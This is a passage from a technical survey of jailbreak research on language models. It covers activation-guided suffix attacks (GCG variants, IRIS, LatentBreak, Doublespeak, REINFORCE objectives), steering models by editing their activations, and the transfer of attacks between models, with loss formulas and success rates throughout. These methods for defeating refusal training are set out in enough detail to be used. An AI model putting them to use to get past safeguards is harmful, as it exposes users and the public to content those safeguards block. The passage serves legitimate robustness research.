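To test this, Cakar and colleagues used AdvBench requests to train one suffix for each loss, with Llama 2 7B and 200 search steps. They tried the suffixes on a separate set of harmful requests and scored the replies in three ways.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
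| GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Single-site loss | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All-site loss | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction erased | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Three other versions of the loss scored between 76% and 81% by the refusal-phrase rule, and at most 3% with either classifier.

Under the HarmBench classifier, the success rates of the all-site suffix and of erasing the direction from the running model differ by 61 percentage points. The refusal-phrase rule makes the suffix look nearly as effective as erasing the direction, but the rule is a poor guide here because Llama 2 often avoids refusal phrases even with no attack.

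The attack therefore made refusal phrases rarer without obtaining harmful answers. Llama 2 could give harmful answers, since it did so for 62% of requests once the researchers erased the direction. The suffix may have left enough of the refusal signal for the model to avoid the task, or it may have disrupted the reply in some other way, but the scores can't distinguish these possibilities.

The experiment is also too small to show that activation objectives don't work. It used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, so the results may not apply to newer models. Each score comes from a single suffix, and the attacks ran for 200 steps, less than half of GCG's usual run. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) gave GCG 500 steps and a separate suffix for each request, and it succeeded on 32% of requests to the same model, as judged by the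 HarmBench classifier. Cakar and colleagues compared the attacks at a stage when none of them worked well.

### Does it help to suppress refusal everywhere?

Because the all-site loss did best by the refusal-phrase rule, Cakar and colleagues conclude in the version published in June 2026 that refusal is distributed across the model. An ICLR 2026 abstract, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, instead ranks the single-site loss above global suppression and concludes that refusal is localised. The two abstracts almost certainly describe the same project, since they are otherwise almost identical, down to the 33-fold speedup for Soft-GCG.

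The earlier ranking probably comes from the figures in *Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), a Harvard course paper by the same three researchers. It reports scores of 82% for the single-site loss, 75% for the all-site loss and 76% for GCG under the refusal-phrase rule.

At least two things changed between the course paper and the 2026 version. In the course paper, Kehe and colleagues trained the activation-guided suffixes on requests from the refusal-direction dataset and the GCG suffixes on AdvBench, while the later experiment used AdvBench for both. The course paper's all-site loss also measured each layer against that layer's own refusal direction, but the 2026 paper uses the direction from layer 14 at every layer. Either change, or chance, could have reversed the ranking.

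The single-site loss scored higher on the HarmBench classifier both times, by 6% to 0% in the course paper and by 4% to 1% in 2026. Both sets of results give little evidence about where refusal happens inside the model. As Cakar and colleagues acknowledge, a loss that covers more sites may do better just because it gives the search a richer gradient.

### Combining activations with words

An attacker doesn't have to choose between the two objectives. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, added the refusal direction to GCG's loss and kept a target reply $y$:

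$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -(1-\beta)\log p(y\mid q\,\Vert\, x) + \beta\sum_{h}(\hat r\cdot h)^2$$

Here $q$ is the request, $x$ the suffix and $\hat r$ the refusal direction. The sum covers the activations $h$ of the last input token at every layer, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The target is also better suited to the model. The researchers erased the refusal direction while the model ran and used its reply as the target, instead of writing an affirmative opening.

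This method, called IRIS, succeeded on 58% of 50 AdvBench requests on Llama 3 8B, compared with 2% for GCG. Llama Guard 2 judged the replies, so the improvement reflects more than the absence of refusal phrases. IRIS still reached 50% with the usual affirmative opening as its target, so the activation term accounts for most of the gain.

The output term also helped. The researchers tried five values of $\beta$, including 1, which removes the target reply from the loss, and got the best results at 0.75. This may help explain why Cakar and colleagues' suffixes achieved so little. Suppressing refusal allows a different reply, but nothing in their loss favours one that answers the request.

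The 2% figure for GCG overstates the contrast. When Huang and colleagues tried the best of GCG's 50 suffixes on all 50 requests, it worked on 18% of them. On average, GCG's suffixes did better across all 50 requests than on the ones they were made for. The researchers suggest that GCG's loss may be a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed, even on the request it targets.

Other evidence for adding an activation term is weaker. Ball and colleagues added a similar reward to GCG's loss, which raised the attack's success rate on Llama 3.2 1B by less than one percentage point. The size of the benefit evidently depends on the model and on how the attacker writes the loss.

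### LatentBreak: choosing synonyms by their activations

Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, use activations to reword the request itself, with no suffix. Their search goes through the request word by word. A language model proposes up to 20 substitutes for each word, and the search runs the target model on each new version $p'$. It then measures how far the activations $z$ at a chosen layer lie from $\mu$, their average over 128 harmless prompts:

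$$d(p') = \lVert z^{(l)}(p') - \mu\rVert_2$$

The search accepts a swap only if it reduces this distance and another language model judges that the request still has the same intent. After each pass through the request, the search sends the rewritten request to the target model and stops if a judge classifies the reply as a jailbreak.

LatentBreak needs access to activations but not gradients, because it only runs the model forwards. It also needs far fewer runs than GCG. With its limit of 30 passes, a 15-word request would require at most 9,000 candidate prompts, compared with GCG's 256,000.

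The most useful experiment changes only the objective. Mura and colleagues built a second version of their attack, LogitBreak, which makes the same kind of word swaps and applies the same check on intent, but chooses words by how likely the model is to begin its reply affirmatively. They tested both versions on 50 AdvBench requests and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the responses.

| Model | No attack | LogitBreak (output objective) | LatentBreak (activation objective) |
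|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 8% | 54% |
| Qwen 7B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0% | 10% | 54% |
| Vicuna 13B | 24% | 30% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 24% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 16% |

This is good evidence that activations can guide a search better than an affirmative opening such as "Sure" can. Swapping a word for a synonym may barely change the probability of "Sure" but move the activations measurably, so the search can progress in small steps.

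The comparison somewhat favours LatentBreak, because Mura and colleagues chose its layer for each model partly by success rate on 50 AdvBench requests, possibly the same ones, while LogitBreak had no comparable tuning. The best layer was the last one on seven of the 13 models in the full study. Activations there are one step from becoming word probabilities, so LatentBreak's objective on those models is close to an output objective. Its advantage may come partly from targeting the model's normal response to harmless prompts rather than one particular sentence.

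In the full study, which used 159 HarmBench requests, LatentBreak had a higher success rate than GCG on nine of the 13 models. It succeeded 28.3% of the time on Llama 3 8B, compared with 1.9% for GCG, but only 10.7% of the time on Llama 2 7B, compared with GCG's 32.7%. The Simple Adaptive Attack, also tested, beat LatentBreak on eight models and reached 91.2% on Llama 3 8B. It combines a long template with a suffix chosen by the probability of an affirmative reply, so its objective depends only on the model's output.

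LatentBreak's main advantage was that its prompts read normally. A filter that flags short stretches of improbable text reduced GCG's success rate to zero on every model, but it reduced LatentBreak's only from 75.5% to 71.1% on Mistral 7B. But this advantage comes from replacing words with synonyms. LogitBreak does the same, so its prompts should also be readable.

### Doublespeak: changing what a word means

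Doublespeak also uses readable text, but the attacker only swaps a harmful word for a harmless one, without measuring activations. To test it, Yona and colleagues reduced each AdvBench request to a single harmful concept. They scored replies using the StrongREJECT criteria and told the judge to interpret the harmless word as the one it replaced.

On Llama 3.3 70B, a single example sentence gave an average StrongREJECT score of 74%, compared with 28% for the plain request. The scores were 31% on GPT-4o, 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on OpenAI's o1. These averages aren't the share of requests that succeeded.

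To trace how the word's meaning shifted towards the harmful one, Yona and colleagues decoded its activations into text at each layer of Llama 3 8B for 29 requests. At layer 12, where the refusal direction is most effective, the word still had its ordinary meaning. They compare this to a security flaw in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

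All 29 requests came from successful attacks. Without similar measurements from failed attacks, the experiment can't show that the timing of the change prevents refusal. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the word may carry a mixture of both meanings, with enough of the harmful one to affect the answer but too little to trigger a refusal. This explanation fits the results on the larger Gemma 3 models, which refused more often as the number of example sentences grew. The smallest Gemma models mostly failed to understand the substitution.

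An attacker could turn Doublespeak into an activation-guided attack by choosing the replacement word according to how far its activations shift. This may improve the attack little, since its success rate stayed between 52.4% and 55.6% whether the replacement was a noun, a pronoun, an adjective or a verb.

### Would a better output objective do just as well?

Most of the evidence for activation objectives comes from comparisons with the 2023 objective, which maximizes the probability of an affirmative opening and doesn't measure the rest of the reply. In an example from Geisler and colleagues, GCG made Gemma 1.1 7B more than 60% likely to start with the target phrase, but the rest of its reply was harmless.

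Their alternative is to optimise the harmfulness of the whole reply. If $R(y,x)$ is a judge's score for reply $y$, the attacker looks for the prompt $x$ with the highest expected score over the replies the model might give:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(y,x)\right]$$

The attacker can't compute this average over every possible reply, so the method estimates its gradient from a few of them, using a standard reinforcement learning technique called REINFORCE:

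$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(R(y_i,x)-\bar R_{-i}\right)\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average score of the other replies. If three replies score 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The search therefore tries to make the harmful reply more likely and the other two less likely. Up to four replies go into each estimate: the usual affirmative target, a random reply, the model's most likely reply, and the likeliest harmful reply found so far.

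This objective raised GCG's success rate from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B and from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, with the search otherwise largely unchanged. The same HarmBench classifier supplied both the training scores and the final results, so the search may have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. A second experiment used a continuous search and took its training scores from a different HarmBench classifier. The gains were smaller on the Llama models, from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 and from 57% to 69% on Llama 3, but success on Gemma 1.1 7B rose from 54% to 84%.

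Much of the benefit came from using the new objective to choose among candidates. On Llama 3, random token swaps chosen using the REINFORCE objective beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. A search can also suppress refusals without targeting activations, as the attack in *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) does.

These results weaken both arguments for activation objectives. Like those objectives, REINFORCE doesn't depend on a single fixed target, because the replies it favours change during the search. It also gets large improvements without a theory of what causes refusal.

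On Llama 3 8B, REINFORCE's 73% success rate is higher than the 58% for IRIS and the 28.3% for LatentBreak, but the studies aren't comparable. Ordinary GCG succeeded 35% of the time on that model in Geisler and colleagues' tests, but only about 2% of the time in each of the other two studies. Huang and colleagues used a different judge and included a safety system prompt, which they found could lower success rates substantially. None of the three studies compares an activation objective with a judge-based output objective under the same conditions. Mura and colleagues' experiment with LogitBreak comes closest, but it used the older affirmative loss.

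Activations may still be more useful early in a search. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments, the judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they give little guidance while every reply is a refusal. Geisler and colleagues address this by including an affirmative reply from the start and scoring partial replies. An activation objective can measure progress before the model produces anything harmful, and it doesn't require generating replies or running a judge at every step.

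## Can a prompt do what editing activations does?

A prompt almost certainly can't put a model into exactly the same internal state as an activation edit, but it can often produce the same behaviour, which is what an attacker wants. A 2026 theorem establishes the first point, though the paper presenting it draws a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports.

### Editing activations while the model runs

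To edit activations, an attacker needs to control the software that runs the model. With an open model, the attacker can attach a function called a hook to any layer. The hook changes the activations at that layer before the computation continues. The attacker can edit the activations for the prompt, the reply, or both.

Editing activations at only a few tokens can be enough to steer a reply, because later tokens keep attending to the edited ones. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared steering throughout the reply with steering only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, the short edits often kept much of the effect and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

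Xing and colleagues' attack blends the activations of a harmful request with those of a similar harmless one, editing only the prompt's activations. It succeeded 94.13% of the time on average across four benchmarks and five open models. When they paired the requests at random instead, the success rate fell to 27.45%, so control over activations doesn't help much unless the attacker knows what change to make. They also warn that the attack isn't directly comparable with text-only attacks because it requires more access.

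A good edit is still usually easier to find than a good prompt. A prompt affects a middle layer only through the layers before it, and the attacker has to build it from a fixed set of tokens. An edit can move an activation at any layer, in any direction and by any amount. Steering along the refusal direction doesn't require a search.

This freedom can help in ordinary text generation. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), vectors trained only at the input did significantly worse than vectors trained at every layer. Real tokens are even more limited than trained input vectors. But the disadvantage of working only at the input may shrink with scale. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) describes later work in which, as models grew, training only input vectors came to perform as well as training the whole model.

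### Why no prompt gives an exact match

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt could produce the activations that steering produces. They proved that if a model's training starts from random weights, then with probability one, no prompt can.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts, and each produces one activation at a chosen layer and position. But activations can vary continuously, so prompts reach only scattered points in the activation space. If an attacker adds a randomly drawn vector to one of these activations, the probability that the result exactly matches one produced by another prompt is zero.

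Attackers don't usually draw vectors at random, however. They compute them from the model's own activations, so the vector depends on the same weights as the points it might hit. The weights could in principle relate the two in a way that always produces a match. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues define a function that measures the mismatch between a steered prompt and a candidate prompt:

$$g(\Theta) = \left\lVert r'(\Theta) - \left(r(\Theta) + v(\Theta)\right)\right\rVert^2$$

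Here $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights, $r'$ for the candidate's activation, $r$ for the steered prompt's activation before the edit, and $v$ for the steering vector. The two prompts match exactly when $g$ is zero.

The proof relies on $g$ being real-analytic, meaning it equals a convergent power series near every point. The operations in most modern language models have this property, and combining them preserves it. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, such as a curve in a plane or a few points on a line. So it is enough to find one setting of the weights where $g$ isn't zero. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand, in one case by switching off most of the model so that an activation depends only on the prompt's length.

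A model with a single weight $w$ shows why this step is necessary. Suppose prompt number $n$ has the activation $w^n$. An attacker averages prompts 3 and 5, subtracts the average of prompts 1 and 3, and gets the steering vector $(w^5 - w)/2$. Adding this to prompt 1 gives $(w^5 + w)/2$. For this to match prompt 3, the weight must satisfy

$$\frac{w^5 + w}{2} - w^3 = \frac{w(w^2-1)^2}{2} = 0$$

which happens only when $w$ is −1, 0 or 1. At $w=2$, for example, the steered activation is 17 and prompt 3's is 8. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of being exactly −1, 0 or 1.

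Suppose instead that prompt $n$ has the activation $nw$. The same averages give a vector of $2w$, and adding it to prompt 1 gives $3w$, which is prompt 3's activation for every weight $w$. Then $g$ is zero everywhere and the argument fails. The hand-built settings show that $g$ is not zero everywhere in real transformers, provided that the prompts used to compute the vector vary in length and wording.

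Training changes the weights, so Mishra and colleagues must also show that training can't create a match. They use a result from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a finite number of ordinary gradient steps can't concentrate randomly initialised weights on a set with no volume. That paper also proves that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation.

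An attacker can make one prompt's activations match another's at one position by using the difference between them as the steering vector. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely breaks at the next token. Their theorems cover adding the same vector at every position. They don't cover copying another prompt's activations at every position, which would match that prompt by construction. They also don't directly cover refusal ablation, which subtracts a different amount from each activation, although a similar proof would probably work.

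The theorems treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, so some long prompts must share an activation. With limited precision, the probability that a prompt reaches a particular steered activation is no longer exactly zero, though this doesn't show that any prompt does. Mishra and colleagues leave the theory of limited-precision models for later work.

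### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts on three small models, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They steered each model away from refusal and, separately, towards an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

The main tool was SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered every prompt from its natural activations. Given steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt on every model, and also on a version of Llama 3.2 1B with 4-bit weights.

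When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position instead of an exact match, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model gave its unsteered reply to it. So the steered activations were far from any natural ones, but the closest natural ones still came from the original prompt.

SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer ones, Mishra and colleagues placed as many as 64 example exchanges before the request, each showing a harmful request and a compliant reply. On Llama 3.2 1B, 32 or 64 examples often stopped the model from refusing. But the more examples they added, the further the activations moved from the steered ones. On the other two models, the distance also tended to grow slightly. The researchers conclude that the examples and the steering stop refusal in different ways.

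This test could miss a shared mechanism because it counts differences in every direction, not only the one that controls refusal. When the edit affects a single layer, the distance at that layer before adding any examples is the length of the steering vector. Suppose steering moves an activation by $(10, 0)$, where the first number is the refusal component, and a set of examples moves it by $(6, 12)$. The examples have covered more than half the distance along the refusal component, but the activation is now $\sqrt{4^2+12^2}\approx 12.6$ from the steered one, compared with 10 at the start. Dozens of examples change what the prompt is about, so they are bound to move its activations in many directions unrelated to refusal. Measuring only the refusal component would have been a better test of whether the two methods share a mechanism.

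The loss of refusal isn't clear-cut either, because the researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. In one of their samples, the user asks for a program to break into a secure network. With 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B responds with a social media program to promote a secure network.

### Can continuous inputs produce any output?

The counting argument applies only to prompts made of real tokens. With soft prompts, the attacker can choose any input vectors. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that every possible set of final activations in a standard modern transformer is produced by some set of input vectors.

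The proof uses the fact that each part of a layer adds its result to its input. The layer normalises the input before computing this result, which limits how large the result can be. Suppose a one-dimensional layer can add or subtract at most 2, and the attacker wants an output of 10. An input of 7 gives at most 9, while an input of 13 gives at least 11. The output varies continuously with the input, so some input between 7 and 13 gives exactly 10. In higher dimensions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an input exists. An attacker who can produce every output of each layer can produce every output of the whole stack.

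Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this on GPT-2 by finding input vectors that produced a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, written years after the model was trained. The model processed all the vectors at once instead of generating the sentence one token at a time. In normal generation, each new input is the model's own previous output, so the attacker can't set it freely. They prove that this restriction removes the guarantee after two steps.

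The theorem also doesn't give an efficient way to find the vectors. Mishra and colleagues put between 1 and 15 trained vectors before a request, and none of these soft prompts reproduced the steered reply. This is consistent with Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, which lets the attacker set every input vector, including those for the request itself.

An attacker who has to specify the whole output learns nothing new from it, even if the vectors are easy to find. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that jailbreaks such as GCG avoid this problem by forcing only the beginning of the output.

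### The same behaviour from a different state

Mishra and colleagues prove that no prompt produces the same activations as steering. This does not establish their conclusion that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", because different activations can lead to the same behaviour. Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that two prompts that differ by a single comma almost surely have different activations, but a model may well give both the same reply.

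A prompted model can give the same reply as one with edited activations because the model's last step discards most of the detail. When the software always picks the most likely token, every activation in a region leads to the same choice. A prompt only needs to reach one point in that region, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues put a steered reply into the prompt and told Llama 3.2 1B to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. The same output can therefore come from different internal states, though an attacker gains nothing from a model that only repeats text in the prompt.

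It is more useful to ask whether a prompt can come close enough to a steered activation to have the same effect, a question Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* offers some evidence from Gemma 2 2B. For 30 prompts in a German task, the study measured how suffixes optimised to imitate steering changed the activations, then removed each suffix and added the change it had caused as a steering vector. A vector averaged over all 30 suffixes reproduced the behaviour on 67% of prompts at normal strength and 80% at double strength. Vectors from individual suffixes did so on 50% and 63%, respectively.

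So at least part of these suffixes' effect was to shift the activations in a way that an edit can copy. The averaged vector may have worked better because averaging removes the peculiarities of each suffix. This was a small test on a harmless task, and the suffixes came from a search that was already designed to imitate steering.

Zhu and Zhu show mathematically how an edit can have the same effect as a prompt on the weighted average that an attention head computes. Suppose an existing token has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and adding a new token to the prompt would contribute a weight of 3 and a value of 6. If an edit gave the existing token a weight of 4 and a value of $(1\times 2+3\times 6)/4 = 5$, the head's output would be the same as with the extra token.

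This works for one head at one layer, with everything else held fixed. If the activation reading from these tokens changes, the match may no longer be exact. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the activation's distance from those for which the match is exact. They don't claim that the two methods are equivalent across a whole model. Their result shows that an edit can reproduce the effect of a prompt, but an attacker with only text would need the reverse.

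### Steering and examples as shifts in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that prompts and edits do have something in common. They treat a model's behaviour as the result of a "belief", meaning the probability it assigns to a concept such as a persona. Steering changes the prior probability of the concept, while examples in the prompt add evidence for it. The two contributions add up in the log odds:

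$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the concept, $x$ the prompt, $m$ the steering strength, and $N$ the number of examples. The constant $b$ sets the starting point, $a$ sets how much steering counts, $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less.

Suppose that $b=-6$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the log odds reach zero, a probability of 50%, after 36 examples. With a steering strength of 1, this takes 16 examples, and with a strength of 2, it takes 4. With 16 examples, steering at strength 1 therefore has the same effect as adding 20 more. The probability changes quickly near this threshold. With 16 examples, it is 12% without steering and 88% at strength 2.

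Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the persona, and steered it at different strengths. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed to cross the 50% threshold, with a correlation of 0.97.

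Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples in a prompt can't be the same mechanism because they produce different activations. That is a fair point about mechanism, but the formula predicts a single probability, and many different activations can give the same probability. Both findings can be true, because in this account a prompt can have the same effect as steering on a particular behaviour even if almost everything else inside the model differs.

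However, the formula has been tested only on choices between "yes" and "no", which are much simpler than writing a detailed harmful answer. It describes averages over many questions, and it stops working when the steering is too strong. Steering had no clear effect on one other model, Phi-4-mini.

### How often does each one work?

For ordinary behaviour, prompts often do better than edits. *AxBench* (2025) tested how well different methods could make Gemma 2 models bring a chosen concept into their replies. On average, prompting beat every steering method, though one came close on the 2B model while falling well behind on the 9B. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) later built edits that imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. These scored higher than prompting on two parts of the same benchmark, but the 2B model's replies became noticeably less relevant to the user's request.

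Jailbreaking is harder to do with prompts because developers have trained the model to resist it. Zhu and Zhu saw a similar pattern when an instruction went against a model's habits. Prompting worked well for making models put the final answer to a math problem in a box, which they tend to do anyway, but steering worked better for making them write it as plain text.

Mishra and colleagues used 572 harmful requests to compare steering with a text attack. The attack forces the reply to begin with a word that normally introduces an answer. The table gives the share of replies without a refusal phrase.

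| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

On most of the ordinary models, forcing the first word of the response worked almost as well as steering, although it produces different activations. This usually requires writing the word into the assistant's turn, which users can't do in an ordinary chat window.

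The scores also overstate how much harmful content either attack obtained. More than half of Qwen2.5 0.5B's replies counted as successes with no attack. Cakar and colleagues' results on Llama 2 showed that a reply without a refusal phrase often isn't harmful. The gap between 92.8% and 99.0% on Llama 3 8B is therefore weak evidence about which attack is more dangerous.

The last row is much stronger evidence that editing activations can succeed where text fails. The model in that row went through latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training to make its refusals more robust. The text attack never worked on this model, but steering still removed refusal phrases from 91.0% of its replies. A lenient judge alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 91 percentage points.

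Mishra and colleagues use this result to argue that a successful edit doesn't imply that a prompt would succeed. The result supports that argument better than their theorem does, because it compares behaviour instead of exact activations. But they tried only one very simple text attack on the hardened model. An optimised suffix or a prompt rewritten in response to the model's replies might still have worked, so the 0.0% is a lower limit on what text attacks can achieve.

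## Do attacks on representations transfer between models?

An activation edit made for one model usually fails on another, unless the two models come from the same base model or the attacker first maps the edit into the other model's activation space. Text that an attacker chose using one model's activations is more likely to transfer, because the other model computes its own activations from the text.

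In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input (such as the words of a prompt), from representation-space attacks, which change the vectors a model computes from the input. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer between models, but that representation-space attacks can transfer only if the two models' representations are geometrically aligned.

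This division depends on what the attack delivers to the model, not on the attacker's objective. GCG and activation-guided text attacks are both data-space attacks because both deliver text. Soft prompts are representation-space attacks, even though their objective targets outputs.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues begin with a simple case that they can solve exactly. A network turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and multiplies it by weights $w$ to get a single output. Another network does the same calculation in different coordinates, related to the first network's by an invertible matrix $Q$:

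$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x)=\left(Q^{\top}w\right)\cdot\left(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\right)$$

The matrices cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input. Data-space attacks, which change the input, therefore transfer perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, but the other network's changes by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. The attack has the same effect on both only if these two numbers are equal, and there is no reason to expect that for an arbitrary $Q$.

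For example, suppose the first network has weights $(2,0)$ and the representation $(1,1)$, so its output is 2. Rotating both vectors 90 degrees clockwise gives a second network with weights $(0,-2)$ and the representation $(1,-1)$, which also outputs 2. Adding $(3,0)$ to the first network's representation raises its output to 8. Adding the same vector to the second network's representation gives $(4,-1)$, which leaves its output at 2. But if an attacker finds an input that moves the first representation to $(4,1)$, the same input moves the second to $(1,-4)$, and both outputs rise to 8.

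### How much of the attack survives a random rotation?

A quarter turn is one particular case, so Gupta and colleagues also let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection. They assume that the attacker uses the most effective vector of a given length, which points along $w$. The transfer ratio $R$ is the effect on the target network divided by the effect on the attacked one:

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}=\cos\theta$$

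Here $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. A ratio of 1 means full transfer. Half the time the ratio is negative, which means that the attack pushes the target in the wrong direction.

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so $R$ is usually close to zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, and the chance that it reaches some level $t$ are

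$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr\left(|R|\ge t\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{(H-1)t^2}{2}\right)$$

With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a 7B or 8B model, the average is about 0.012. An attacker would need a vector about 80 times as long to have an effect of the same size on the target, and that effect would still have the wrong sign half the time. The chance that the ratio is 0.1 or more in either direction is at most about 3 in a billion.

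In Gupta and colleagues' formula, the average magnitude of harm falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, while the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially. Going from 1,024 dimensions to 4,096 halves the average, from about 0.025 to 0.012, and lowers the bound on the chance of a ratio of at least 0.1 from 1.2% to 3 in a billion. Gupta and colleagues introduce these results differently, saying that the magnitude itself falls exponentially.

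The proof is a better explanation of why representation-space attacks should fail to transfer than of why text attacks succeed. Perfect data-space transfer follows directly from the assumption that both networks compute the same function, and no two separately trained chat models do. The later tests on Llama 2 and recent commercial models showed that GCG suffixes often fail to transfer too. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation.

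### Image classifiers and soft prompts

Their first experiment comes close to the conditions of the proof. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture on the CIFAR-10 dataset, changing only the random seed. All reached about 95% accuracy. They then looked for a single perturbation that would make 20 images from one class look like another chosen class. In some runs they added it to the pixels, and in others to the activations at one of four layers.

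Perturbations to the pixels and to the activations worked equally well on the attacked classifiers. The pixel perturbations worked about as well on other classifiers, but the activation perturbations succeeded much less often on them. Allowing larger activation perturbations didn't improve transfer, and neither did optimising against as many as seven classifiers at once. The exception was the earliest layer, where an attack occasionally transferred somewhat, possibly because the networks hadn't yet diverged much there.

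For language models, Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts made to attack one model mostly had no effect on others with the same embedding size. They sorted eight models into three groups by embedding size. The group with 4,096 dimensions, for instance, contained a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. They attacked each model five times with AdvBench requests, using soft prompts of 80 vectors, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the replies for harmful detail.

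This result is weaker than the one for image classifiers. The search was unstable, so some soft prompts barely worked on the model they were made for, and the researchers say this limits their conclusions about language models. They also cite the 2023 transfer results for GCG instead of testing text suffixes on the same eight models. A direct comparison might have shown a smaller gap between soft prompts and text.

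Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3B Llama 3 model separately on three datasets and saved each version every 200 steps up to 800, which gave them 13 models including the original. Soft prompts made for one model consistently worked on others, often as well as on the attacked model, even when the two were fine-tuned on different datasets.

The researchers compared the models' activations on 100 ordinary texts. The average cosine similarity between two models' activations for the same text was above 0.9 for every pair of variants and below 0.05 for independently trained models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of the activations, was above 0.99 for the variants and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independently trained models.

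The two measures give different results because CKA is unaffected by rotation. Two models' activations can form almost the same pattern in different coordinates, as they do for the two networks in the proof. Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates, so it better indicates whether an attacker can copy a vector from one model to another. Gupta and colleagues caution that neither measure is proven to predict transfer.

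### Why images rarely transferred

The study was originally prompted by a puzzling result about vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested adversarial images on more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer between them. This was puzzling because adversarial images transfer between image classifiers, and adversarial text sometimes transfers between language models.

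"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" used gradients to optimise images that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimised against but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision component or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

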